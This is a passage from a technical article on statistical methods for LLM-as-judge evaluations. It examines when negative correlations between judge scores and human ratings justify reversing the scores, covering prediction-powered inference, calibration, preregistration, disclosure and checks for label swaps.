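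The number λ sets how far to trust the judge, and it can be negative. Suppose the human ratings average 2.9, and the judge averages 3.6 on the rated items and 3.8 on the rest. A judge that agreed with people would suggest that the unrated items are slightly better than the rated ones. If it correlates negatively with people, they are probably slightly worse. With λ = −0.5 the estimate is 2.9 − 0.5 × (3.8 − 3.6) = 2.8. (Putting the judge's mean over all items in place of its mean over the unrated ones changes only the best value of λ, and not by much when people rated few of them.)

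Reversing the judge's scores first makes no difference here either, so the researcher never has to say that the judge is backwards. On a 1–5 scale, the judge's averages become 2.4 and 2.2, the best λ becomes +0.5, and 2.9 + 0.5 × (2.2 − 2.4) is again 2.8.

The estimate stays centered on the right value for any λ fixed in advance, provided that people rated a random sample, because the two judge means are equal on average. A bad λ only adds noise. With n rated and N unrated items, the value that minimizes the noise is

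λ = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge scores]

Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that, apart from the factor 1 + n/N, the best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human ratings from judge scores. Using it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r² ÷ (1 + n/N). Because r is squared, correlations of −0.6 and +0.6 give the same reduction, which approaches 36% as the unrated items come to outnumber the rated ones. With the interview study's 60 rated and 3,500 unrated items, it would be 35%. A 36% reduction makes an estimate from 100 human ratings as precise as one from about 156 ratings without judge scores.

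This is the most convincing form of the defenders' argument, but λ changes more gradually than reversal does. Reversal flips the sign of the scores when r crosses zero, whereas λ passes smoothly through zero, so a judge with a correlation of −0.05 gets almost no weight instead of having its scores fully reversed.

The software may not allow this reversal. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that λ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when a judge's predictions run opposite to the truth. This makes some estimates, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, harder to compute, and one of their remedies is to clip λ to that range. They say an average needs no clipping.

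Their own Python package, ppi_py, nevertheless restricts an automatically chosen λ to between 0 and 1 in its functions for the estimated mean and its confidence interval. A judge with a negative correlation gets λ = 0, so its scores have no effect and the estimate is the human average, 2.9 in the example. Neither the function for the mean's p-value nor the package's bootstrap (which computes an interval by resampling the data) restricts λ this way. A user could therefore get a confidence interval that leaves out the judge's scores and a p-value that uses them in reverse, from the same data.

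In the R package ipd, *ppi plusplus mean* also turns clipping on, and the RDocumentation page for *calc_lhat_glm* describes the resulting value as lying in [0,1]. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) defines λ as a constant between 0 and 1. Eyre and Madras noticed the clipping in the open-source code and left it out of their own code.

Clipping λ at zero is a safe default because, at worst, it leaves the judge's scores unused when they run opposite to the human ratings. Anyone who wants to use those scores can supply a negative λ by hand in ppi_py or reverse the scores before calling the function. Either choice overrides a safeguard, so they should report it and preferably determine the sign from a separate set of human ratings.

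With few human ratings, λ is noisy. Eyre and Madras found that PPI++ can then do worse than simply averaging the ratings, and they note that fitting λ to the same small sample may also bias the estimate. If the scores are jointly normal and unrated items are plentiful, a fitted slope improves on the plain average only when r² is more than 1/(n − 2), which means a correlation beyond about ±0.35 with 10 ratings but only ±0.13 with 60. Eyre and Madras propose ridge regression, which adds a positive constant to the variance in the denominator of λ. This pulls λ toward zero, so the judge's scores count for less whether λ is positive or negative.

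The method produces an average with a margin of error. It doesn't provide a score for each item or justify claiming that the reversed judge agrees with people. Comparing two systems requires human ratings of both. Thomas and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't stop p-hacking.

### Calibrated scores and regression models

A researcher who needs a corrected score for every item can fit a model that turns judge scores into predicted human ratings. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose one called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has a hidden human preference score, and that the judge's own hidden score is

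judge = β × human + γ × covariates

The covariates are features, such as length or sentiment, that might make the judge's scores differ from people's. To fit the model, the researcher gets the judge's probability for each possible score, either from the language model's output probabilities or by having it score the answer many times. The researcher then converts those probabilities into one hidden score per answer. An ordinal regression, which treats the ratings as ordered steps instead of exact quantities, predicts the human ratings from the hidden scores and the covariates.

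The model allows β to be negative, so it can reverse a judge's scores. But a reversal may turn out to be unnecessary once the right covariate is included. The judge in the earlier example was partly right about accuracy but rewarded length. Its score was the human rating plus 1.74 × length, which in Bridge means β = 1 and γ = 1.74. If length were left out, the same model would reverse the judge's scores.

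Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two benchmarks and found that it brought the judges closer to human ratings, even without covariates. Bridge also gives confidence intervals for β and γ, so a researcher can see whether the data are sufficient to determine the sign. As with any other choice based on human ratings, though, the fit's accuracy needs testing on ratings that weren't used to make it.

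Other calibration methods can rule out a reversal without the user noticing. Isotonic regression, a common choice, normally fits a curve that never goes down, so if a judge's scores fall as human ratings rise, the fitted curve is nearly flat. Calibration also combines well with prediction-powered inference. The software described in ppi_aipw's *Package overview* first puts the judge's scores on the human scale and then estimates the mean.

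*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It treats the judge's scores and the human scores as outcomes in a single regression, rather than using the judge's scores to predict the human ones. The predictors are the grader, the language model that wrote the answer and the item it answered. The regression estimates which model is better and how the graders differ, whereas Bridge produces corrected scores. It is Bayesian, so it returns a range of values with their probabilities instead of one best estimate. The Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this for small or noisy samples.

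The simplest version of the regression would mishandle a backwards judge, because it assumes that each grader is equally strict with every model and that the difference between models is the same for all graders. Suppose people give model A an average of 7 and model B an average of 5, while the judge gives A 5 and B 7. The regression would find two equally strict graders and no difference between the models. To detect the disagreement, the researcher has to add an interaction between grader and model, which lets the difference between models vary by grader. Dubois and colleagues use this interaction to look for judges that favor their own model family, and an interaction between grader and item to find disagreement about particular questions.

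In one of their simulated examples, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, was below zero even though the judge had not reversed the scale. The regression showed that the human graders gave higher scores throughout. Removing this constant difference raised agreement substantially. Reversing the judge's scores because alpha was negative would have made a correct ordering wrong.

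### Preregistration when the judge already exists

Preregistration works in most fields because the data don't exist yet when the researcher commits to a plan. But Thomas and colleagues observe that a researcher can run a language model, look at the results, revise the analysis and only then register a plan, and nobody reading the plan can tell.

Their solution is to commit to a procedure before the model exists. The researcher finalizes the whole procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on things like price, benchmark score and the share of invalid replies.

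The protocol would have blocked 73.9% of the hacks on the peer-review task, 72.7% on the diet task and 6 of 7 in the preregistered test, which are the failure rates given earlier. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the samples are small. The 95% interval is 53.5% to 87.5% for the 23 peer-review hacks and 58.2% to 83.7% for the 44 diet hacks. A researcher who strategically registered the configuration with the best record would still have failed at least 60% of the time. When the diet data contained a planted true effect, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did, so the protocol didn't seem to reduce statistical power.

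Waiting for a new model without committing to anything offers much less protection, because the researcher can search again when it arrives. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

The protocol needs some adapting before it fits reversal, because Thomas and colleagues tested whether a false conclusion carries over, not whether the sign of a correlation does. If today's judge correlates at −0.6 with human ratings because it misreads the scale, the next judge may read it correctly, and a registered instruction to reverse the scores would then turn good scores into bad ones. It is safer to register the rule, such as the 40/60 split above, and apply it to the new judge's scores to decide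 whether to reverse them.

Researchers validating a judge can also register their plan before collecting human ratings, an option that Thomas and colleagues' setting doesn't offer. This works even if the judge already exists, because the correlation also depends on the human ratings, and nobody can have chosen the judge's sign to fit ratings that people hadn't given yet. Reusing old ratings with a new judge gives weaker protection. If both the old and new judges give longer answers higher scores, and people happened to prefer short answers in that sample, the same chance disagreement will appear with both judges.

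### Disclosing a reversal that has already happened

Researchers often learn that they needed such a rule only after they have seen a negative correlation, reversed the scores and written half the paper. The reversal is then post hoc, however the paper describes it, but full disclosure lets readers judge it. A disclosure for an invented study of two systems might contain the following.

| What to report | Example |
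|---|---|
| The scale in the prompt | 1 to 5, with 5 as the most coherent |
| Both correlations, and the ratings behind them | −0.35 as scored and +0.35 reversed, from the same 40 answers |
| Both versions of the main result | As scored, A 3.8 and B 3.2; reversed, A 2.2 and B 2.8 |
| When the choice was made | After the comparison with human ratings and after seeing that A led |
| Why | The reversed scores fit the ratings better; a check of the script found no error |
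| What else could have changed | Two other prompts tried; three other criteria, which would also have been reversed if negative |

The timing matters because a researcher who saw the systems' averages before reversing the scale could have been steering toward a winner, even without meaning to, while one who reversed it first could not. The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly because it includes choices that never came up.

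A paper needs to say more than "scores were reverse-coded," because readers will take that to mean a scoring key required the reversal, as on a personality questionnaire. The correlation of −0.35 belongs in the main text, since it is the result of testing the judge as designed, and the reversed analysis can follow as exploratory. If the original and reversed scores rank different systems first, as they do in the table, the judge's scores can't support a claim about which system is better.

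Disclosure depends on the researcher's memory and candor. Thomas and colleagues argue that reporting checklists have had limited effect because they rely on self-report. Publishing the judge's raw replies, the script and the item-level human ratings lets readers check what the researcher reports. Readers can undo a reversal such as 6 − s if they have the individual scores, but not if they have only a pass rate or composite.

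The researcher can also still test the reversal properly by recording the formula 6 − s and then having people rate 60 more answers. The 40 ratings that suggested the reversal serve as the data for choosing the sign, and the correlation on the 60 new ratings is as valid as if the split had been planned from the start.

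## Why the correlation is negative: a coding mismatch or a failing judge

A split sample can show whether a negative correlation is real, but not what caused it. The cause may be a coding mismatch, where the judge's assessments were sensible but the prompt, script or data file assigned the wrong meaning to its replies. Or the scores may accurately reflect the judge's assessments, and people disagree with them. A researcher can correct a mismatch, but reversing the scores doesn't fix a judge that scores another quality, such as length.

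The correlation alone can't settle which it is, but its size is a useful first clue.

### How unusual a strong negative correlation is

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues includes 13 correlations, ten Pearson's r and three Spearman's ρ, which range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The lower values come mostly from open-ended counseling and from clinical text rated on several dimensions. If a script had swapped the labels in these studies, it would have changed only the sign of each correlation. A correlation of −0.7 therefore looks like the result of an ordinary working judge with its labels swapped.

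A correlation of −0.1 looks more like the result of a weak judge and an unlucky sample. Weak judges are not rare. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the average of three people's ratings for image generation, but only 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for making up acronyms. For the two small models that Tiwari tested, the 95% intervals were 0.145 to 0.405 and 0.178 to 0.491. If a judge's true correlation is 0.156 and people rate 30 items, the sample correlation will be negative about 20% of the time, but below −0.3 less than 1% of the time.

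Published correlations probably make judges look better than they are. A researcher who gets −0.5 may rewrite the prompt or drop the judge before publishing, so a review would never find that result. The highest correlation in the healthcare review, 0.938, is for only one of a rubric's five dimensions, and another, 0.833, is for only a subset of clinical summaries. Thirteen studies is also a small sample. If one judge in five had a negative correlation, all 13 results would still be positive about 5% of the time.

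Suppose that 2% of scripts swap the labels of a working judge, and that a correctly coded judge's correlation with human ratings falls below −0.4 only 0.5% of the time. A correlation that low then has about an 80% chance of coming from a swap. If correctly coded judges fall that low 5% of the time, the chance drops to 29%. All of these rates are guesses, but even a 29% chance is high enough to justify an hour of checking for a swap. It is too low to justify reversing the scores without checking.

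### Checks that don't use the human ratings

The easiest check is to read the exact prompt the model received, with every variable filled in, and write down what each possible reply means. The question may be about faults instead of merits, a worked example may be scored in the other direction, or the reply may be a ranking in which 1 is the best. The researcher then compares these meanings with the line of the script that turns replies into numbers. If they don't match, the negative correlation comes from the coding and not from a failing judge.

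If the files agree, the next step is to have the judge score some items with obvious answers. The items need to vary in length as well as quality, because a judge that rewards length would give a short, correct answer a low score, just as a reversed scale would.

| Test answer | Working judge | Labels swapped | Judge scoring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | High | Low | Low |
| Correct and long | High | Low | High |
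| Wrong and short | Low | High | Low |
| Wrong and long | Low | High | High |

The researcher should run these items through the whole script, since a test typed into a chat window would miss an error in the code. A few items are enough, because a judge that was guessing would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten out of ten good-and-bad pairs backwards. A judge that gets these obvious pairs right may still rank decent answers above excellent ones, but the cause would then be something other than a swapped label.

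Many judges also return a short explanation with each score. If an explanation praises an answer that the script records as a 1, the labels are probably swapped. If it criticizes a low-scoring answer, the coding is fine, and the researcher needs to find out why people liked the answer.

In their interview study, Han and colleagues read the judge's explanations for the excerpts where it disagreed most with people. In one, an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2.00 for Faithfulness because the interpretation added information that the speaker had not explicitly stated. In another, a model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this description 5.00, and people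 gave it 2.22.

A sample made up of excerpts like these would produce a negative correlation for Faithfulness without any coding error. The judge used the scale in the right direction but applied a narrower definition of faithfulness than the human raters did. Reversing its scores would penalize every interpretation that stays close to the speaker's words, including the good ones. These excerpts are not typical, because Han and colleagues picked them for their large disagreements.

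Explanations can also show that the human ratings or the input are at fault. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges all objected to the same false claim in an answer about LED televisions, and all three also objected to a false claim about SD cards. A researcher can look up such claims. In the same study, the explanations showed that the LLM judges had taken one input string to mean that a fact was absent.

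However, a judge's explanation does not always describe the answer accurately. The healthcare review describes judges that misrepresented answers or made up flaws, and one that changed a matching problem instead of evaluating the solution. The researcher therefore has to read the answer too.

A model may also misread a correct prompt. For example, 5 might be the best score in both the prompt and the script, while the model gives 1 to the best answer, as in a ranking. Its explanations would then praise the answers it scores 1. If it does this every time, reversing the scores recovers its judgments. If it does this only sometimes, rewording the prompt and scoring everything again is safer.

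The last check is whether each judge score is paired with the human rating of the same item. Pairing them at random gives a correlation near zero. But if someone sorts the judge's file from best to worst and the human file from worst to best, then pastes the columns together, the correlation will be close to −1 however good the judge is. Joining the files by item ID prevents this mistake, and looking up ten items in both original files would reveal it.

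These checks let a researcher test an explanation they thought of only after seeing the negative correlation. That the model used 1 as the best score is a guess until the researcher finds that obviously good answers get 1s. If the checks find no mismatch, the judge disagrees with people for unknown reasons, and the correlation is the only evidence for reversing its scores.

### A template that swapped YES and NO

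*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same item when the wording of the prompt changes. A score of 1 means the verdict is always the same. In the first version of the benchmark, most factuality templates asked whether a response was accurate. Template 4 asked "Does this response contain factual errors?", so YES meant the opposite of what it meant in those templates.

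Eight of the nine judges scored about 0.63 on factuality, and the ninth, Mistral 7B, scored 0.714. Eight models from several companies are unlikely to be equally inconsistent by coincidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the cause by separating the templates. Verdicts under templates 3 and 4 differed about 97% of the time, while verdicts under pairs without template 4 almost never differed. After correction, the eight judges scored 1.000 and Mistral scored 0.882.

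The first version partly attributed the low scores to ambiguous factual claims, but the corrected scores are 1.000, so there is no remaining inconsistency for ambiguity to explain. It is also unclear about how the scores were corrected, since it says that the corrected values "exclude or normalize" template 4. Excluding the template would show only that the judges were consistent on the other templates, while normalizing its replies would show that they also answered its inverted question consistently with the rest.

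JudgeSense compares a judge with itself, but the same mismatch would reverse the judge's correlation with human labels. Suppose half of the statements are accurate, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the accurate statements and 90% of the inaccurate ones. Its correlation with the human labels is +0.8. If the judge answers template 4 and the script misreads YES as "accurate", the judge appears to be right only 10% of the time, and the correlation is −0.8. Swapping how the script reads YES and NO fixes this completely, and the template's wording is enough to justify the swap.

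If only one item in five uses template 4, the correlation is still positive, at 0.48. The judge would look mediocre, and a researcher who checks for a swap only when the correlation is negative would miss it. Reversing all the scores would give −0.48, while reversing only the scores from template 4 would restore 0.8.

For the first version, Bellibatlu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent, and they removed the six of the 125 factuality pairs that it flagged. A score of 0.63 on the other 119 means that about 44 pairs still produced opposite verdicts. A model can classify two questions about the accuracy of the same response as paraphrases even when the same answer to both would have opposite meanings.

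Bellibatlu and colleagues later withdrew this version and listed the inverted template among its defects. Another defect was that the correct candidate came first in every item where the judge chose between two candidates. Eight judges had answered A on every such item, which the first version attributed to a preference for the first option or possibly to the way the data were built. Since A was always the right answer, the data can't show whether these judges assessed every item correctly or chose A regardless of content.

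Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 880 items and an automatic audit of its 20 templates. The audit requires both templates in a pair to accept the same set of answers, and no answer may stand for opposite conclusions. It also rejects templates that invert the question, use vocabulary from another task or nearly duplicate each other. Researchers with several prompts could adopt the first two rules with almost no effort. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules can't prove that two prompts ask for the same judgment. During the rebuild, they found further defects, each of which had passed every check not designed to detect it.

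In the first version, Mistral often described a summary as "somewhat coherent" instead of giving a digit from 1 to 5, and the parser marked these replies as unreadable. A script that gave unreadable replies the lowest score would have turned mild praise into a 1. If Mistral gave such replies mostly for good summaries, this scoring could have pushed the correlation with human ratings below zero.

A negative kappa, by contrast, can occur without anything being reversed. On coherence, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral had kappas of −0.053 and −0.082 between the two wordings. The first version called such judges "anti-correlated with themselves", but with about 375 comparisons each, the standard errors are roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so both values are compatible with zero. A constant difference between the two wordings can also make kappa negative, as with Krippendorff's alpha earlier.

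### Two metrics whose names give the direction

The negative correlations in the interview study should have been expected. Han and colleagues left Harmfulness and Stereotyping out of the judge's composite because their correlations were negative, but a high score on either metric is bad by definition. If better interpretations contain less of both, the correlations should be negative. A rule that drops metrics with negative correlations would have kept Harmfulness only if the better interpretations were more harmful.

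The published averages for the five models show what reversing the two metrics would have changed:

| Judge's composite | Rank correlation with human composite | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two metrics, as published | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| With both metrics as scored | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With both metrics reversed | 0.60 | 1.03 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the error differs, and it is smallest when the two metrics are coded in the wrong direction. This is because the judge's other three metrics average well above the human ratings, and adding two scores close to 1 lowers the composite toward those ratings. A researcher who chose the convention with the smallest error would reward models for harmful and stereotyped responses.

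Using Stereotyping on its own is more tempting, because its rank correlation with the human composite is −0.87, which becomes +0.87 after reversal. The next best metric, Coherence, reaches 0.67, and Faithfulness and Correctness each reach 0.60. Faithfulness and Correctness do better than reversed Stereotyping against the human ratings of coherence, where both reach 0.90, but a paper could still truthfully report that a correctly reversed Stereotyping score was the best predictor of overall interpretive quality.

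The Stereotyping averages run only from 1.000 to 1.022 on a 1–5 scale. If the judge scored each response as either stereotyped or not, these averages match four flagged responses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two for Command R+, one each for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3, and none for GPT-5.1. The correlation then depends on eight flags among 3,560 responses. Two more flags, both on GPT-5.1's responses, would have changed it from −0.87 to −0.37.

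People rated only 60 of the responses. A random sample of that size would have about a 13% chance of including at least one of the eight flagged responses. The correlation therefore compares how often the judge flagged each model's responses with how well people rated other responses from the same model.

Han and colleagues conclude that the two metrics are uninformative for this purpose and that future studies can leave them out. The near-constant scores support that conclusion much better than the negative sign does. Whether a high score is good or bad depends on how each metric is defined, which is a separate question from whether the metric is useful.

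### Criteria that a good answer should fail

Many newer benchmarks give the judge a checklist of criteria for each question instead of a single scale, and some of the criteria describe mistakes. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,337 criteria written by legal experts for questions about Chinese law, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The judge decides only whether a response meets a criterion, and a program adds up the points. A "met" verdict therefore raises the score if the criterion is positive and lowers it if the criterion is negative.

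A judge can easily answer whether the response is good instead of whether it meets each criterion as written. Suppose a checklist has three positive criteria worth 8, 8 and 10 points and one mistake worth −10. A good response that meets all the positive criteria and avoids the mistake scores 26. A poor one that meets only one 8-point criterion and makes the mistake scores −2. If the judge marks the mistake as "met" when the response avoids it and "not met" when the response makes it, the scores become 16 and 8. The good response still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 28 points to 8.

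The total can therefore correlate positively with human ratings even if the judge gets every negative criterion backwards. A subscore made up mostly of negative criteria, such as safety, would show the problem more clearly and could well correlate negatively. Even then, reversing the total would be wrong, because it would also reverse the positive criteria, which the judge read correctly.

OpenAI explains this risk at length in the grading template for HealthBench, its benchmark of medical conversations. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, uses the same template. The template instructs the grader to return whether the criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not", and adds that a good response should get "false" on a criterion with negative points. The grader also receives the number of points, including the minus sign.

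Criteria about omissions are harder still, because "fails to mention the side effects" is true when something is absent. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the nose and throat, the judge must point to specific offending content to return "true" on a negative criterion. An omission has no such content, so a judge that applied this rule literally would never report one. The prompt therefore has a separate rule for omissions, under which the judge checks only whether the required information is missing.

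Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, set the direction of the score in code instead of leaving it to the judge. They use a separate prompt for mistakes, which they call pitfalls, and the judge replies PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT without seeing any points. The program then records PRESENT as 0 and NOT_PRESENT as 1 because the criterion is a pitfall. Parsing can still go wrong, since a careless search for PRESENT would also match NOT_PRESENT.

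Their statistical model estimates how well each criterion separates good responses from bad ones, and constrains that estimate to be positive. If someone coded a pitfall backwards, the model could give it little weight but could not reverse it. This constraint avoids the unnoticed reversals that users of the psych package complained about, but it means the coding must be correct from the start.

There is little evidence on how often judges get negative criteria wrong. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with checklist scores as the reward, once with positive criteria only and once with penalties as well. The positive-only version scored higher on two medical benchmarks (66.2 vs. 63.2 and 75.3 vs. 74.2). They attribute this to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria and cite the HealthBench paper, but give no error rate. Penalties could also have made training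 harder in other ways. The second comparison is uncertain too, because the paper elsewhere reports 79.5 for what seems to be the same positive-only setup.

The studies that measure agreement with people combine both kinds of criteria. Chen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports macro F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 and quotes 0.709 for HealthBench. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

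Such averages could hide a complete reversal on the negative criteria. If 15% of the criteria were negative, a judge that got all of them backwards and was right on 93% of the others would still agree with people 79% of the time. A judge that never reported a mistake could also look accurate on the negative criteria if most responses avoided the mistakes they describe.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring the judge's rates of false accepts and false rejects on each line of the checklist. These rates show which lines to rewrite, while a single reliability figure for the whole checklist does not. A researcher with only a few human labels per line could still calculate the two rates separately for positive and negative criteria. A judge that answers the wrong question on negative criteria would have high rates of both errors on those criteria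 and low rates on the positive ones.

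## Whether the sign holds on new data

If the prompt and the script are sound, the evidence for reversing the scores comes from the items that people rated. But the researcher wants to use the reversed scale on other items, such as the rest of the batch or answers from next year's systems. If the judge's scores rise with quality on those items, reversing them makes a working measure wrong.

### The chance of getting the sign wrong

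A sample correlation r varies around the true correlation, and its distribution is lopsided when the true value is far from zero, because r can't go beyond ±1. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that removes most of the lopsidedness:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

With n independent items, z is approximately normally distributed around the transformed true correlation, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

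Fisher's transformation converts a true correlation of 0.2 to z = 0.203. With 30 ratings, the standard error is 1/√27, or 0.192, so zero is 1.05 standard errors below the center of the bell curve. About 15% of such samples therefore have a negative correlation even though the true one is positive. Likewise, a true correlation of −0.2 looks positive in about 15% of samples.

The table gives the chance of a wrong sign for other cases. Its last column gives the number of ratings needed for a one-sided 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting the sign. This requires the true z to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors from zero, so n = 3 + (2.487/z)².

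| True correlation | 30 ratings | 60 ratings | 100 ratings | 300 ratings | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 4% | 618 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% | 154 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 24 |

Chance is therefore a poor objection to reversing a judge whose correlation is −0.6 on 60 ratings, and a serious one at −0.15.

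Studies that correlate the average scores of whole systems have far fewer data points. With five systems and a true correlation of 0.5, an exact calculation for jointly normal scores gives a 16% chance of a negative result. Fisher's formula gives 22%, but it is rough for so few points.

The interview study by Han and colleagues covered five systems. Its correlation of −0.87 between Stereotyping and the human composite has an approximate 95% interval from −0.99 to +0.05. The interval for its headline correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.60 to +0.97. The judge scored 712 responses from each system, but that doesn't narrow these intervals, because the sample size is the number of systems. People rated only 12 responses from each system, so the human averages are also noisy.

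The formula also assumes independent items. If people rate ten answers to each of ten questions, the effective sample size is between 10 and 100, depending on how much the answers to one question have in common. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this. Even a bootstrap that resamples individual responses can give a wider interval than Fisher's formula. For the weaker of the two judges that Tiwari tested, the formula gives 0.17 to 0.38, while resampling the 300 responses gave 0.145 to 0.405.

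### Significant results with the wrong sign

In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Gelman and Carlin call a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign, given a true value and a sample size.

Suppose a judge's true correlation with human ratings is 0.1 and people rate 30 items. A two-sided 5% test will give a significant positive correlation 7.5% of the time and a significant negative one 0.65% of the time, so about 8% of significant results have the wrong sign. That share is 23% if the true correlation is 0.05 and 0.7% if it is 0.2. A significant correlation is therefore unlikely to have the wrong sign unless the judge is nearly useless, in which case reversing its scores makes little difference.

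When a researcher finds a negative correlation in a sample, the probability that the true correlation is positive also depends on how common backwards judges are. Suppose 95% of judges have a true correlation of +0.2 and the other 5% have one of −0.2. The table shows how often a negative sample correlation comes from a judge whose true correlation is positive.

| Result in the sample | 30 ratings | 100 ratings |
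|---|---|---|
| Any negative correlation | 76% | 31% |
| Significantly negative, one-sided 5% test | 19% | 0.4% |

If 5% of judges are backwards, a researcher who reverses every judge whose scores correlate negatively with 30 human ratings will be wrong in three out of four reversals. The 5% is a guess. The true share could well be lower, and then an even larger share of the reversals would be wrong.

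### Positive within every prompt, negative overall

Even if a large sample establishes the sign of the overall correlation, that sign can mislead a researcher who uses the judge to choose among answers to the same prompt. In the invented example below, people and a judge use a 1-to-9 scale to rate three answers to each of three prompts. People find privacy notices dull and enjoy jokes, while the judge gives higher scores to formal writing.

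| Prompt | Answer | Human | Judge | Judge reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | A | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| | B | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| | C | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Recipe | A | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | C | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Joke | A | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| | B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| | C | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Within each prompt, the judge orders the answers exactly as people do, so the correlation is +1. Over all nine answers, it is −0.80. Reversing the scores improves both of the usual measures, raising the overall correlation to +0.80 and cutting the mean absolute error from 4.0 to 1.3. But it also changes the correlation within each prompt to −1, so the reversed judge picks the worst answer to every prompt, where the original picked the best.

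The overall correlation combines two parts:

overall r = between r × √(B_h × B_s) + within r × √(W_h × W_s)

Here "between r" is the correlation between the prompts' average human and judge scores, and "within r" is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. B_h and B_s are the shares of the variance in the human and judge scores that lie between prompts, and W_h and W_s are the shares within prompts. In the example, 90% of the variance lies between prompts for both sets of scores, so the overall correlation is −1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.8.

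*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking GPT-5's top-scored answer to each prompt captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect picks would have given over random ones. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

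Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Under the formula, the judge's ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the prompt averages had correlated at −0.1 instead of about +0.53, the overall correlation would have been slightly negative, even though the judge would have been just as good at choosing between answers to the same prompt.

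In a version of the test with two answers per prompt, the judge captured 21.1% of the possible gain. Reversing its scores would have made it pick the other answer each time and score −21.1%, which is worse than choosing at random. Reversal also cannot separate answers that the judge scores equally. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers to the same prompt.

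Landesberg accepts the overall correlation for comparing whole models across many prompts, although the correlation of the models' averages is a more direct check. To choose among answers to the same prompt, a researcher needs the within-prompt correlation, which requires at least two rated answers per prompt. The interview study can't provide it because people rated only one interpretation of each sampled excerpt.

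Averages can also hide disagreement about individual items. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which the system-level rank correlation was 1, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Reversing a judge's scores because of a negative system-level correlation might therefore reverse many correct scores of individual answers.

### Narrow ranges and selected outputs

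A correlation also depends on how much the rated items differ. Suppose people rate only items from a narrow band of judge scores, where the standard deviation is a fraction u of its usual size. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the band is

u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If a judge's correlation with human ratings is 0.6 over the full range, it falls to 0.22 when u is 0.3. The correlation is still positive, but the chance that a sample of 30 shows a negative one rises from 0.02% to 12%.

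A lack of variation in the human ratings can do the same, as a study of entity alignment illustrates. Entity alignment means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film or a disease. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested three judges on the decisions of alignment systems and scored 102 pairs of entries themselves as the human reference. Across all pairs, the judges' rank correlations with the human scores were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92.

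When the prompt showed the judges the system's decision, the correlations on the 52 non-matching pairs were still 0.78 to 0.87. On the 50 matching pairs they were only 0.23 to 0.41. The two annotators had scored every matching pair high, with an average of 9.8 out of 10, so their scores varied little. Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out that this alone would lower the correlation. If the true correlation for such pairs is 0.23, a new sample of 50 would give a negative correlation about 6% of the time, and a researcher who saw only that sample might reverse the scores of a judge whose overall correlation is around 0.9.

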